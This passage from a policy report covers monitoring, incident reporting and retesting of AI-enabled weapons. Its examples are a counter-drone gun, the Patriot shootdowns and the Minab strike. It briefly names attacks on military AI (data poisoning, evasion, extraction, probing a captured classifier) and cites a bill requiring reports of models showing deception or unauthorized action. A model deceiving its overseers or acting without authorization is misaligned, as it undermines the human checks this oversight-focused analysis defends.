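A good overall recognition rate can hide a failure in one condition. Suppose one drone in ten arrives at night, and the classifier recognizes 93% by day but only 60% by night. The overall rate is 89.7%, and the chart raises no alarm. A separate chart for night encounters would raise one after about 20 of them, but the quiet airfield would take two and a half years to see that many. Separate charts also produce more false alarms. If the program sorts encounters by light, weather and drone type, each encounter enters three charts, and false alarms become about three times as frequent. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns of the same problem when hospitals monitor many features of a model at once. The program should therefore keep separate charts only for the conditions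 in which a failure would matter most, and rely on trials or replays for the rest.

To score an encounter, someone has to know that the object was a hostile drone, and missed drones are the most likely to leave no record. If a degraded gun recognizes 80 of 100 drones and half of the 20 it misses go unrecorded, the log shows 80 drones recognized in 90 encounters, or 89%, and the gun appears to be working normally. No choice of *h* can correct this. The unit needs a way to identify drones that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as radar tracks or wreckage, and it should count the encounters in which nobody could determine what the object was. If that count rises, the recognition rate has become less reliable even if it hasn't changed.

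### Signals that need no ground truth

A program can get faster warnings from unlabeled data. Testers can compare the latest images with those from the test, using distances like the ones described earlier, or watch the confidence score the classifier attaches to each answer. These methods use every object the camera picks up, including birds, so even a quiet airfield supplies plenty of data.

Changed inputs don't always reduce performance. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shift in the mix of inputs lowers accuracy only to the extent that the model receives more of the inputs it gets wrong. Monitors that compare inputs react to any change, so they can react more strongly to a harmless change in the color of the sand than to a rare new drone.

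Confidence seems more closely tied to performance. If a classifier's confidence is accurate, an average of 0.93 means that about 93 of 100 labels should be correct. But confidence can stop matching accuracy in unfamiliar conditions, as it did for the Air Force's experimental targeting program, and that is when testers want to use it. Confidence also stays the same when only the correct label changes, as with the farmers' quadcopter.

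In one of the broadest recent comparisons, Nguyen and colleagues tested 15 existing label-free methods and a new one of their own on 14 datasets in which the data changed between training and use. Half of the datasets were tables, and the others were images or text that a separate model had converted into numbers. They counted a change as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, and set each method to give false alarms on 5% of batches when nothing had changed.

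On one dataset of incomes, 12 of the 15 existing methods raised an alarm every time, even though accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift. Maximum mean discrepancy, a widely used method for comparing inputs, flagged at least 91% of batches on six of the seven harmful shifts. It also raised an alarm every time on five of the seven harmless shifts, so its alarms were weak evidence of harm.

Their own method briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own answers on a new batch while staying correct on a small set of labeled examples. This is easier when the new batch differs from familiar data, so the method raises an alarm when it is easy. They tried it on two models. With the better model for each dataset, it caught at least 99% of batches on six of the seven harmful shifts and 71% on the other. But it also raised an alarm at least 92% of the time on hospital data where accuracy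 had risen by 2.3 points. With the weaker model, it caught only 19% of batches of tissue images on which accuracy had fallen by 8.9 points. For the main results, they tuned a setting for each dataset using examples of the known shift. A program facing a new threat wouldn't have such examples, but a fixed setting performed about as well on average. The method doesn't cover changes in the correct label.

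Evidence from aerial images is closer to the gun's task. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three classifiers to recognize types of terrain and buildings in one collection of images, then tested them on two others. The smallest classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one of the new collections. Statistical tests on groups of 16, 32 or 64 images generally detected the shift more often as the groups grew, and one test detected it consistently even with 16. Methods that judged each image separately took under 4 milliseconds per image, but at a 95% true-positive rate their false-positive rate was 83% to 88%, little better than flagging everything. For the gun, these results favor a daily check on a batch of images over a warning light that reacts to each object.

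In another experiment, false alarms were a bigger problem than missed shifts. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a monitor on 800 combinations of classifier and shift. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800, but in 106 of them it did so before the shift began or also raised one on a matching data stream with no shift, leaving 694 valid detections.

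Some newer methods aim to detect only harmful changes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) gives a proof that its monitor can do this under certain assumptions about the shift and the true labels. The monitor doesn't need the original training data, which would help a military unit whose supplier won't share them. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a method by Amoukou and colleagues that trains a second model to estimate the first one's errors. But an enemy can produce a drone that neither model was trained on, and then the error estimates may be as wrong as the first model's labels.

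### What an alarm can justify

A label-free alarm by itself justifies an investigation, but rarely more. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* reports that none of the recent methods it reviews connects its output to an operational response, so the program has to decide in advance how it will respond to each alarm.

An alarm based on scored encounters is stronger evidence, but it should also lead to an investigation before a trial. With the threshold of 85 out of 100, about 71% of alarms are real if 10% of checks take place after performance has fallen to 80%. If only 2% do, the share drops to 31%, and a program that went straight to a trial would usually be testing a gun whose performance had not fallen.

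Investigators can look for a dirty lens, an unlogged update or a new type of drone, and break the results down by condition. They should also collect new results, because the encounters that set off the alarm were an unusually bad run and using them again to estimate the recognition rate would exaggerate the decline. The sequential test works well here because investigators know what each object was and don't have to wait for enemy drones to appear. The unit flies a friendly drone past the gun in varied conditions, about 54 times on average, without telling the crew the schedule. Passing the test doesn't rule out a weakness against a new enemy drone, so investigators should also replay any recordings of one.

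Some drops in performance don't last. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used a CUSUM chart to track the share of cancers that an AI system found. The chart showed a temporary drop and, later, a permanent one that required changes to the model. A week of fog could cause a temporary drop in the gun's performance, and the unit would need a plan for fog more than a full retest.

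A restriction on use can come before the investigation is complete if it causes little disruption and a real decline would be dangerous. After a night-time alarm, it is easy to decide to post a second lookout at night, but much harder to decide to switch the gun off, because the airfield may have nothing better. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) suggests that an alarm may lead operators to stop using a model and retrain it. That response suits a service with a safe substitute.

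A full retest is justified when new evidence confirms that performance has fallen below the acceptable level and the program can't tell how far the problem extends. If investigators trace the decline to a scratched lens, replacing the lens and running a short check is enough. If they can't explain the decline, or if crews have stopped trusting the alarms, only a trial with troops will show what the unit can still do. If the new results point to 85%, the gun performs worse than it did in its earlier test but still well enough for the airfield. The program should then replace the 90% figure that commanders use for planning, but it doesn't need a full retest.

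## Performance reports and accidents in service

All methods for detecting a decline depend on units sending results back from the field. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 requires the program manager's sustainment plan to include "the criteria that will trigger OT&E, LFT&E, and reporting" on the system's performance after fielding. (OT&E and LFT&E are operational and live-fire test and evaluation.) Taken literally, this wording is odd, because nobody would have to report until the system met one of the criteria.

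A criterion for repeating tests is not enough without reports from the unit using the system. Suppose the counter-drone gun must be retested if it recognizes fewer than 85 of the last 100 hostile drones. Nobody will know that this has happened unless the unit is already reporting how many the gun recognizes. The required monitoring plan and test organizations' duty to document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment both help a little, although that duty appears among the rules for running tests. The manual doesn't specify who in the unit reports, how often or to whom.

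A program can plan for two kinds of report. Routine reports continually supply the figures that officials compare with the criteria for retesting. When the system meets a criterion, the unit and the program must send a more detailed special report, by a deadline, to whoever decides whether to retest.

### From a log entry to new limits on use

Suppose that one night the gun's classifier labels a medical helicopter as a drone. The soldier hears the rotors and holds fire. There is no wreckage and nobody is hurt, so the event could easily disappear. In a program that handled it well, it would go through six steps:

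1. **Log.** The gun's computer saves the raw video, the label, the score and the software version.
2. **Report.** The soldier adds what the crew saw and did. Within 24 hours the air defense officer sends the report to the program manager and the operational test agency.
3. **Review.** Engineers and testers replay 40 stored recordings of helicopters. The classifier mislabels 11, nearly all of them flying straight at the camera.
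4. **Trigger decision.** The program's criteria include any crewed aircraft labeled as a drone, so the agency's commander has 14 days to decide on a trial, and orders a small one.
5. **Test.** A friendly helicopter makes 30 approaches, by day and night, past crews who don't know the schedule and whose gun is unloaded. They try to fire at it three times.
6. **Revised limits.** Until a new classifier passes the same trial, crews must check by radio before they fire at anything coming from the direction of the hospital.

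The new limit changes how crews use the gun, so the next reports have to show whether the radio check lets too many drones through.

Developers want the helicopter recordings for retraining, while testers want them for the independent dataset. The agency should set some aside for the testers before it gives the rest to the developers.

The process is most likely to fail at the review if the report goes only to the program manager, who has reasons to avoid a test.

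### What a useful report contains

| Item | Entry for the helicopter | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Software and model version | Software 7.3, with the exact model file | Find out whether the fault began with an update, and which other guns have it |
| Conditions | 2:10 a.m., light rain, head-on at 900 meters | Compare the event with the tested envelope |
| System output | "Drone", score 0.71 | Tell a wrong label from a wrong response to a correct label |
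| Operator action | Held fire after hearing rotors | See that the soldier, and not the software, prevented an accident |
| Outcome | Helicopter landed; the hospital confirmed its identity | Score the output against ground truth |
| Number of uses | 212 helicopters and 9,400 objects in all that quarter | Turn the event into a rate |

The manual already requires test plans to trace how data and models have changed from version to version. If every report includes the version number, testers can match each event to that history.

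The number of uses is the easiest item to leave out, because most uses go without a problem. Without it, a count of complaints can send testers to the wrong site. Suppose that in one quarter the crew at the desert airfield files 12 complaints about false alarms and a crew on the coast files 4. Over the same period, the desert gun classifies 6,000 harmless objects and the coastal gun 400. The coastal crew has therefore complained about 10 in every 1,000 objects, compared with 2 in every 1,000 for the desert crew.

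A falling number of complaints can even be a bad sign, because crews switch off a gun they no longer trust, and a gun that is off causes no complaints. If the coastal crew halves its use of the gun, complaints should fall from four to two although nothing has improved.

The reviewer also has to choose the right denominator for an error rate. One mislabeled helicopter among 9,400 objects is an error rate of about 0.01%. Only 212 of those objects were helicopters, so the rate that matters to their pilots is about 0.5%.

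Voluntary reports alone can't establish how often a problem occurs. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, and it warns people who use the data that the number of reports doesn't show a problem's frequency.

### How field reports mislead

Crews notice false alarms, but many missed drones leave no trace. Reports from service therefore tend to make a classifier look too sensitive when it may also be missing drones. If developers respond by raising the cut-off for an alarm, crews will complain less, but the classifier will miss more drones and the airfield will be less safe.

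Crews are often unsure what happened to a target. A drone that drops behind a line of trees may have crashed or dived. Suppose crews fire at 36 drones and claim to have shot down 27, but find wreckage from only 18. The gun's lethality could then be anywhere from 50% to 75%. A report form that offers only "hit" and "miss" hides this range, so it needs a box for "unknown".

The problem is worse for long-range strikes, where nobody on the attacking side may see the target up close. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, discussed it with O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. He said the biggest risk depends on "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than on whether a person or a machine decides.

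A recording can reveal a camera's range or a unit's position, so the unit classifies it. Engineers without the right clearance may then get only a one-line summary, such as "misidentification at night", which doesn't help them find the fault. The program can remove the place and time and release the images, or have testers with clearance replay the recording.

A supplier might keep logs from service on its own servers and in its own format, and the manual's rules on access to developers' data and models don't mention these logs. If the supplier chooses which logs to hand over, it can withhold evidence of problems with its own product. The contract should entitle the government to the raw logs in a form its testers can read.

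Units also have reasons not to report problems. Soldiers may expect a report to start an inquiry into their own conduct, and a commander who loses the gun for a month after reporting three false alarms is unlikely to report a fourth. Reviewers can use automatic logs to measure underreporting. If the gun's log shows that crews overrode 40 alarms and they reported six, they are reporting 15% of them. Reviewers should track that share as well as the number of reports, because a well-publicized accident can make crews report more even when the gun is no worse than before.

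### When one accident is enough

A single accident is usually weak evidence of how often a system fails. Suppose the program claims that the gun mistakes a friendly crewed aircraft for a drone at most once in 10,000 passes. After 5,000 passes it makes its first such mistake, and the crew shoots the aircraft down. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one mistake in 5,000 passes is 39%. A 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one in 200,000 to one in 900, so the claim could easily be right.

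The same accident is much stronger evidence of a flaw if it comes soon after a change. Suppose officials thought there was a 5% chance that an update contained a flaw that raised the error rate to one in 100. A flawed gun would have a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in its first 100 passes, compared with 1% for a sound gun. A mistake in those 100 passes would therefore raise the chance that the update is flawed from 5% to 77%.

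An accident can also reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought of. Testers can then look for it on purpose, as they did with the head-on helicopters, and they will learn more from a few dozen staged approaches than from waiting years for another accident.

A single accident should lead to a test when the harm is grave and reviewers can't trace the cause to a problem confined to one gun. If a broken cable caused the accident, the unit can replace the cable, check the gun and inspect the others. If the cause lies in software or training that every unit shares, or if nobody can find it, every unit may be at risk. The same rule should apply to a near miss when only luck or an alert soldier prevented the harm, since the classifier's error was just as bad.

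Programs might spend their test budgets on the most recent accident. A program that can afford only one trial a year might save more lives by investigating a common fault that gets no news coverage. An accident should therefore automatically prompt a review and a decision on whether to retest, but the size of any trial should depend on what the review finds.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defense system that can identify and engage targets largely by itself. In 2003 its software used rules written by people rather than a learned model, but its crews, like the soldier with the gun, had to decide whether to trust a label they had little time to check.

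On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base and killed both of its crew. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft had not answered the battery's identification signal, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide. On 2 April, after the system reported a ballistic missile, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet over Iraq and killed the pilot.

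Britain's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, identified several causes of the Tornado's loss. The Patriot's criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile were broad, and nobody had narrowed them to fit the threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew had trained on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't easily compare its picture of the airspace with other units'. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

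The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, about 4,500 for every missile. This is an extreme case of the effect described earlier, in which alarms become less reliable as real threats become rarer.

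Patriot's friendly-fire rate also depends heavily on the choice of denominator. The system engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of its engagements were against its own side. The two losses also amount to one in about 20,000 sorties. The first figure is the better guide to how far a crew should trust the software's order to fire, and the second is closer to the risk a pilot took on each flight.

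More testing alone might not have prevented the shootdowns. According to the Defense Science Board, training exercises had repeatedly shown that the identification equipment worked poorly, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, later wrote that operational tests before the war had already revealed misclassified tracks, and that neither the software upgrades nor the crews' training dealt with the problem properly. Another test of the same kind would have found the same fault, but the program did not use its reports and test results to make repairs or limit the system's use.

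An operational test could have revealed more if friendly aircraft had surrounded the battery, some of them had failed to answer the identification signal, and the crew had lost contact with its headquarters.

The ten days between the two shootdowns were too short to plan and run such a test. Even a quick trial that re-created the first accident might have missed the second, which happened differently. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how a headquarters reacted to the false missile track by ordering launchers from standby to ready, without realizing that a battery was set to fire automatically. After a fatal accident in wartime, commanders need restrictions within hours, and these should cover more than an exact repeat of the accident.

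### The strike on the school in Minab

The Minab case is harder to judge because the main findings are secret. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school. Some reports put the death toll at 168 or more. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*).

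The military relied heavily on AI that day. The Maven targeting platform helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude through Maven to generate and rank targets.

US officials have confirmed little in public. The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, Shalev reports. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe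 of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had still not released them on 26 November, according to O'Connor. The UN mission announced in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That finding concerns the strike's legality and doesn't establish that the AI made an error.

Most of what is known about the causes of the strike comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which cited officials involved in the unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School* (Erfan, 2026) lists the causes the investigation named: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline goes further than this list, in which the only cause involving AI is that people relied on it too much.

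Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. Both could be true, since a person can approve a recommendation without checking it. Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the war had largely performed their tasks as programmed. That could include software that correctly processed an outdated record.

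Where the fault lay matters more for a decision on retesting than who made the final call. The published accounts are consistent with three kinds of fault, which may have occurred together.

| Possible fault | What it would mean at Minab | Could a retest reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The software misread its data or ranked a weak target too high | Yes, if testers know the correct answers from independent evidence |
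| Data | The records still showed a military building | Only if testers compare the records with fresh evidence |
| Human use | Staff approved the target without a proper check | Only if real staff work at a wartime pace and testers plant errors |

Testers can easily miss a fault in the data. If they take their correct answers from the same outdated records, they will score the school as a correctly chosen military target. An audit of the records would be cheaper and more revealing. If analysts checked 300 entries against new images and found that six buildings had changed use, that 2% error rate would suggest about 20 similar errors in a list of 1,000 targets.

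A test of how people use the system should involve the staff who use it in service, working at the pace they would face there. At 1,000 targets a day, one team working without a break would have 86 seconds for each target, and ten teams would have about 14 minutes. Testers could add 50 outdated entries to an exercise list of 1,000 and count how many the staff catch when they have ten days to review the list, then when they have one. If the staff caught 45 at the slower pace and 20 at the faster one, the department would know that the process was unsafe at the faster pace, even if the software worked as designed.

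The published evidence points more to the data and how people used the system than to the model. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets. Kane and Chaudhry warn that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates encourage people to defer to them. They also argue that testing a system once and then relying on it indefinitely makes no sense for generative models, which perform many tasks and change constantly. This evidence supports a new operational test with targeting staff, since repeating the model's recognition test would miss most of these problems. The reported staff cuts alone would be a reason to retest, because the unit using the system had changed.

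Deciding on that test doesn't require settling the dispute over AI's role, and the decision shouldn't wait for a review of blame, which can take nine months. The harm was grave, the causes under discussion could affect other targets, and US forces kept using the process, with 13,000 strikes in the first 38 days.

### Two reporting schemes before Congress

In 2026 members of Congress proposed to make some reports compulsory. Section 1501 of the annual defense bill, the broader of two main proposals, would set up one program for the whole Defense Department to collect and analyze reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A House subcommittee's draft from May appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

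The draft defines an incident as unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, or a material loss of performance in realistic conditions. It also includes near misses, so the gun's crew would have to report the one involving the helicopter. A unit might argue that a person, not the AI, caused the harm at Minab, but if the software had recommended the school as a target, the near-miss clause would make it hard to avoid reporting.

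The draft addresses the biases in field reports by calling for non-punitive reporting, protecting service members and contractors who report in good faith, and requiring a way to share logs and model data quickly. However, it asks only for "prompt" reports and sets no deadline. The yearly report to Congress would have to give the number of incidents reported but not the number of uses, so members would see a misleading raw count.

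An official would classify each case as needing a local, program-level or department-wide response. For the last two, the Secretary of Defense would coordinate whatever responses seem appropriate, "such as remediation, retesting, mitigation measures, or deployment restrictions." Retesting is therefore optional. Department-wide cases also require a corrective plan, and the department would have to confirm that it had carried out any measures in the plan before it continued using the system. As written, this means checking that a repair was installed, but doesn't clearly require testing whether it works.

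Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, is narrower. Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), the duty to report would fall on companies that supply the department with frontier models, which are large general-purpose models that the Secretary designates as important to national security. Their first report would be due within one of two deadlines:

- **72 hours** after discovering theft of a model, an attempt by a foreign adversary to gain access, a compromised supply chain, or tampering with training data, prompts or safety filters
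- **7 days** after discovering a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by the model, such as deception or unauthorized action, that the company had not already disclosed

The Secretary would have to notify the armed services committees within a further seven days. These deadlines suit security breaches. They would be of little use for the gun, because its classifier isn't a frontier model, and an outdated target record probably wouldn't count as an incident. The required information includes the affected model, the suspected cause and the likely effect on missions, but not the operator's action or the number of uses.

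S. 4656 requires realistic operational testing before the department deploys a high-consequence system and continuous monitoring afterwards, but it doesn't require a retest in response to reports or monitoring results. The reports would go to an under secretary, the contracting officer, Cyber Command and several other offices, but not to the test director, though the Secretary could add recipients.

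Neither scheme was in force on 8 December 2026. Gillibrand introduced S. 4656 on 2 June, when it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. In October a bipartisan group of senators proposed further reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Both chambers released new versions on 8 December, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* describes disagreements they still had to resolve.

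The May draft of section 1501 therefore shows what its sponsors wanted but may not match the final law. Section numbers have also changed. A provision on regional test centers was section 213 in May and is section 217 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The incident program may likewise have a different number in the final text, so it is safer to search for it by subject.

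Adding one sentence to either scheme could connect reports to tests. The sentence would require every serious report to go to the operational test agency, whose commander would have 14 days to state in writing which tests, if any, to repeat.

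## When live-fire testing should be repeated

A live-fire retest makes sense only if a change may have altered how well the system withstands attack or what its weapon does to the target. An operational retest checks whether troops can still accomplish their mission. A change can make a system worse at its job without making it easier to destroy, or vice versa. Some changes to the counter-drone gun therefore call for only one kind of retest, while others call for both.

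| Change to the gun | Reason for an operational retest | Reason for a live-fire retest |
|---|---|---|
| A new screen layout slows the crew | The unit may stop fewer drones | None |
| The AI computer moves from a bunker to a thin metal box on the mount | None, if the gun works as before | One fragment could now disable the classifier |
| The shells get a new fuse | Crews may have to fire differently | The shells may do more or less damage to a drone |
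| Developers retrain the classifier on images from an unchecked source | Recognition may have changed | An enemy may have corrupted the images |

US policy counts attacks on data and software as live-fire threats, although the law on live-fire testing is much narrower. Under that policy, the retrained classifier needs a live-fire test, with no weapons fired.

### The live-fire statute

Congress passed the law in 1986 after a dispute over the Bradley, an armored troop carrier. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, recounts that Air Force colonel James Burton struggled for years to get the Army to let him fire live antitank weapons at the Bradley under realistic conditions. At the time, no law explicitly required tests with live rounds.

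The law is now section 4172 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, and it requires two kinds of test:

- **Survivability tests** for vehicles, weapon platforms and conventional weapon systems that have features to protect their users in combat and are "major systems", a category that depends mainly on cost. The Secretary of Defense can add other systems.
- **Lethality tests** for missile programs, for munitions programs that plan to buy more than a million rounds, and for other conventional munitions programs that are major systems.

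None of these programs may go beyond low-rate production until testers have finished the test and Congress has the report. Each program pays for its own test.

In 1987 Congress extended the live-fire testing requirement to upgrades. An upgrade must be tested if the Secretary of Defense determines that it is likely to significantly affect the survivability of a covered system, or the lethality of a munition or missile. This retest requirement has more force than anything in the rules on follow-on operational tests, because the upgrade cannot enter full production until the test is complete.

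The live-fire law restricts production, and a program that sends new software to vehicles already in service isn't producing anything. The Secretary could still order a test, but the law doesn't require the update to wait for one. Staff in the test director's office have warned that the services could avoid the live-fire requirements, according to Military Times. A drone with nobody aboard has no protective features for its users, so the survivability requirement probably doesn't cover it unless the Secretary adds it. Under Instruction 5000.98, which is broader than the law, the Department of Defense applies live-fire testing to any system that can degrade or destroy forces or missions and is critical to the department's operations.

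Officials call the usual test of a complete, combat-loaded system a *full-up system-level test*. Testers include the fuel and explosives because damage can spread. For example, a fragment might cut a fuel line and start a fire that reaches the ammunition, which a test on an empty hull wouldn't reveal. The statute's definition of "configured for combat" doesn't mention software, so a fully loaded vehicle with its AI switched off would arguably qualify. Testers should run the fielded software anyway, since a hit that cuts a camera cable could leave the AI acting on bad data.

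The Secretary can waive the full-up test if it would be too expensive and impractical. Under the instruction, the program manager first estimates the cost of the full test and of the alternative, which combines component trials and simulation. The service's acquisition executive then sends a waiver request through the test director, who reviews whether the alternative is adequate. The Secretary then certifies the waiver to Congress and explains how the department will evaluate the system instead.

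A waiver is normally due before a program enters development. An update to a fielded system may never pass through that stage, so it is unclear when its waiver would be due. In time of war or mobilization, the President may suspend any part of the section.

### What the manuals add for AI

Every test in the statute involves firing munitions. The requirement to test attacks on AI comes from the department's own manuals, so the department could drop it without asking Congress. The test director's office (DOT&E) announced in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it would overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals.

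Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 requires live-fire tests of AI-enabled systems to include four named kinds of attack and "counter-AI techniques" in general. *Data poisoning* corrupts training or test data, as with the mislabeled drone pictures described earlier. *Evasion* is an attempt to deceive the finished model, as Russian crews apparently hoped to do with striped trucks. *Interrogation* means querying a system to learn about it. The manual's glossary defines *extraction* as retrieving information from data "using AI techniques", which describes an ordinary use of AI, so testers presumably should use the normal security meaning, in which an attacker recovers the model itself or the data behind it.

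Testers should retest the guns if training data came from an unchecked source or if the enemy captures a gun. Enemy engineers could query a captured gun's classifier for as long as they liked, so testers should find out how much the enemy could learn and whether that would make the other guns easier to deceive.

The manual also tells testers to consider the larger *attack surface* of AI, all the places where an attacker could interfere, including data, models and sensors. Good monitoring can enlarge it, because if the gun sends its recordings back for retraining, an enemy can influence the next version of the classifier by choosing what to fly past the camera. A program that adds such a connection should test it as a possible route of attack.

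The companion volume on survivability and lethality, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024), requires testers to evaluate the three parts of survivability against electronic attacks as well as shells. For the gun, testers would ask whether an enemy can get a deceptive pattern in front of the camera (*susceptibility*), how many drones would get past as a result (*vulnerability*), and how long the crew would take to notice and reload an earlier version of the software (*recoverability*).

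Manual 5000.99 also covers generative AI and reinforcement learning, which Manual 5000.101 excludes, so a program with a language model still needs some survivability testing.

Manual 5000.99 comes closer than the instruction to setting out a procedure for repeating live-fire tests. Each program must keep a *mission-based risk assessment*, which identifies the attacks that could stop the mission and recommends remedies and tests. The program's test team must update it throughout the system's service as the threat, system, environment or mission changes. The manual's examples of such changes include "recurring software releases", so the team should at least review every release, though it may not need to test each one. The program manager must also make test assets available throughout the system's service, including some that testers can destroy. This takes planning, because ten years into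 service every vehicle may be assigned to a unit.

### What physical firing can show about software

A skeptic could object that live-fire testing has little to do with software. A shell does the same damage to armor plate whichever version of a classifier the vehicle is running, and firing live rounds is an expensive way to look for bugs.

That is true of the plate, but software can decide whether the shell hits that plate at all, and from what distance and angle. It therefore helps decide whether armor or a warhead meets the conditions in which testers tried it. A short formula separates the two effects:

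Chance that a hit destroys the target = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Each *w* is the share of hits that land in a particular place and manner, and each *v* is the chance that such a hit destroys the target. Testers measure the *v* values by live fire. A software update usually changes only the *w* values, which testers can often estimate from simulation or recordings. They need new shots only if the update causes a meaningful share of hits to land in a place or manner for which *v* is unknown.

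Live-fire testing can matter after an update to an AI-enabled system, but most updates do not call for repeating it. Manual 5000.99 calls for reports on likely hit locations and miss distances, which gives programs a baseline for comparison.

The manual requires independent evidence that a simulation is accurate enough before it can replace live tests, but programs don't always pay for that work. The test director's office (DOT&E) reports that in fiscal 2025 it disapproved one test plan and one test strategy because both lacked the resources to validate simulations. It also found that some models of physical damage omitted certain ways a system can fail.

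### A new model chooses where a missile strikes

With an antitank missile's old software, 80% of hits landed on the turret roof and 20% on the engine deck. In live-fire tests, a hit on the roof destroyed the tank 90% of the time and a hit on the engine deck 60% of the time. The chance that a hit destroyed the tank was therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 84%.

A new model finds tanks more reliably but tends to hit them in a different place. In simulation, 10% of its hits land on the roof, 30% on the engine deck and 60% on the rear of the turret, where nobody has tested the warhead. If *v* is the chance that a hit on the turret's rear destroys the tank, the overall chance that a hit destroys it is 0.27 + 0.6*v*, or anywhere from 27% to 87%. The new model matches the old one only if *v* is at least 95%.

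This calls for physical firing. According to the test director's office, DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-effects manuals cover weapon characteristics, target vulnerability and delivery accuracy. The update changes where the warhead hits but not the warhead itself, so testers can concentrate on the turret's rear. They could start by driving warheads into it on a rail, which costs less than launching missiles. They could then launch a few complete missiles to check that they hit where the simulation predicts.

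Simulation would have been enough if all the new strike points had been on the roof and engine deck. For example, an even split between the two would give 75%, a worrying result that testers could calculate without new shots. Testers should also check the missile's new approach path, because it could give an enemy's active defense more time to shoot the missile down. Instruction 5000.98 requires survivability testing of offensive weapons if the enemy is likely to use such a defense.

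### A retrained classifier in an active protection system

An active protection system guards a vehicle by detecting an incoming rocket and firing an interceptor at it. Its classifier has a fraction of a second to tell a rocket from a bird or debris.

Suppose that with the old classifier, the system intercepted 90% of rockets, about 10 meters from the vehicle. Debris from those interceptions got through the armor 2% of the time, and missed rockets got through 80% of the time. The overall chance that a rocket or its debris would get through the armor was 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 9.8%.

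The retrained classifier raises interceptions to 95% but takes 10 milliseconds longer. A rocket moving at 300 meters per second covers 3 meters in that time, so the interceptor now meets it about 7 meters away. If debris from that distance gets through 10% of the time, the overall risk to the crew is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 13.5%, which is higher than before the retraining despite the better interception rate.

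Replaying old radar and camera recordings would reveal the delay, but measuring the 10% figure requires firing rockets at an unoccupied vehicle. Testers should replay recordings after every update, and fire rockets when the interception distance leaves the tested range or the classifier has to handle a new kind of rocket. In this example, the delay justifies physical firing unless earlier tests included interceptions at 7 meters. If the new classifier responded as fast as the old one and recognized at least as many rockets of each type, the replay would be enough.

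The replays should include harmless objects too. A false alarm wastes an interceptor, and the explosion could injure soldiers walking beside the vehicle.

There is also a strong case for applying the statutory trigger to this update, because the law primarily emphasizes casualties among a system's users. Whether the vehicle's manufacturer has produced anything new should matter much less than it does under the current wording.

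### A route planner exposes a drone to more fire

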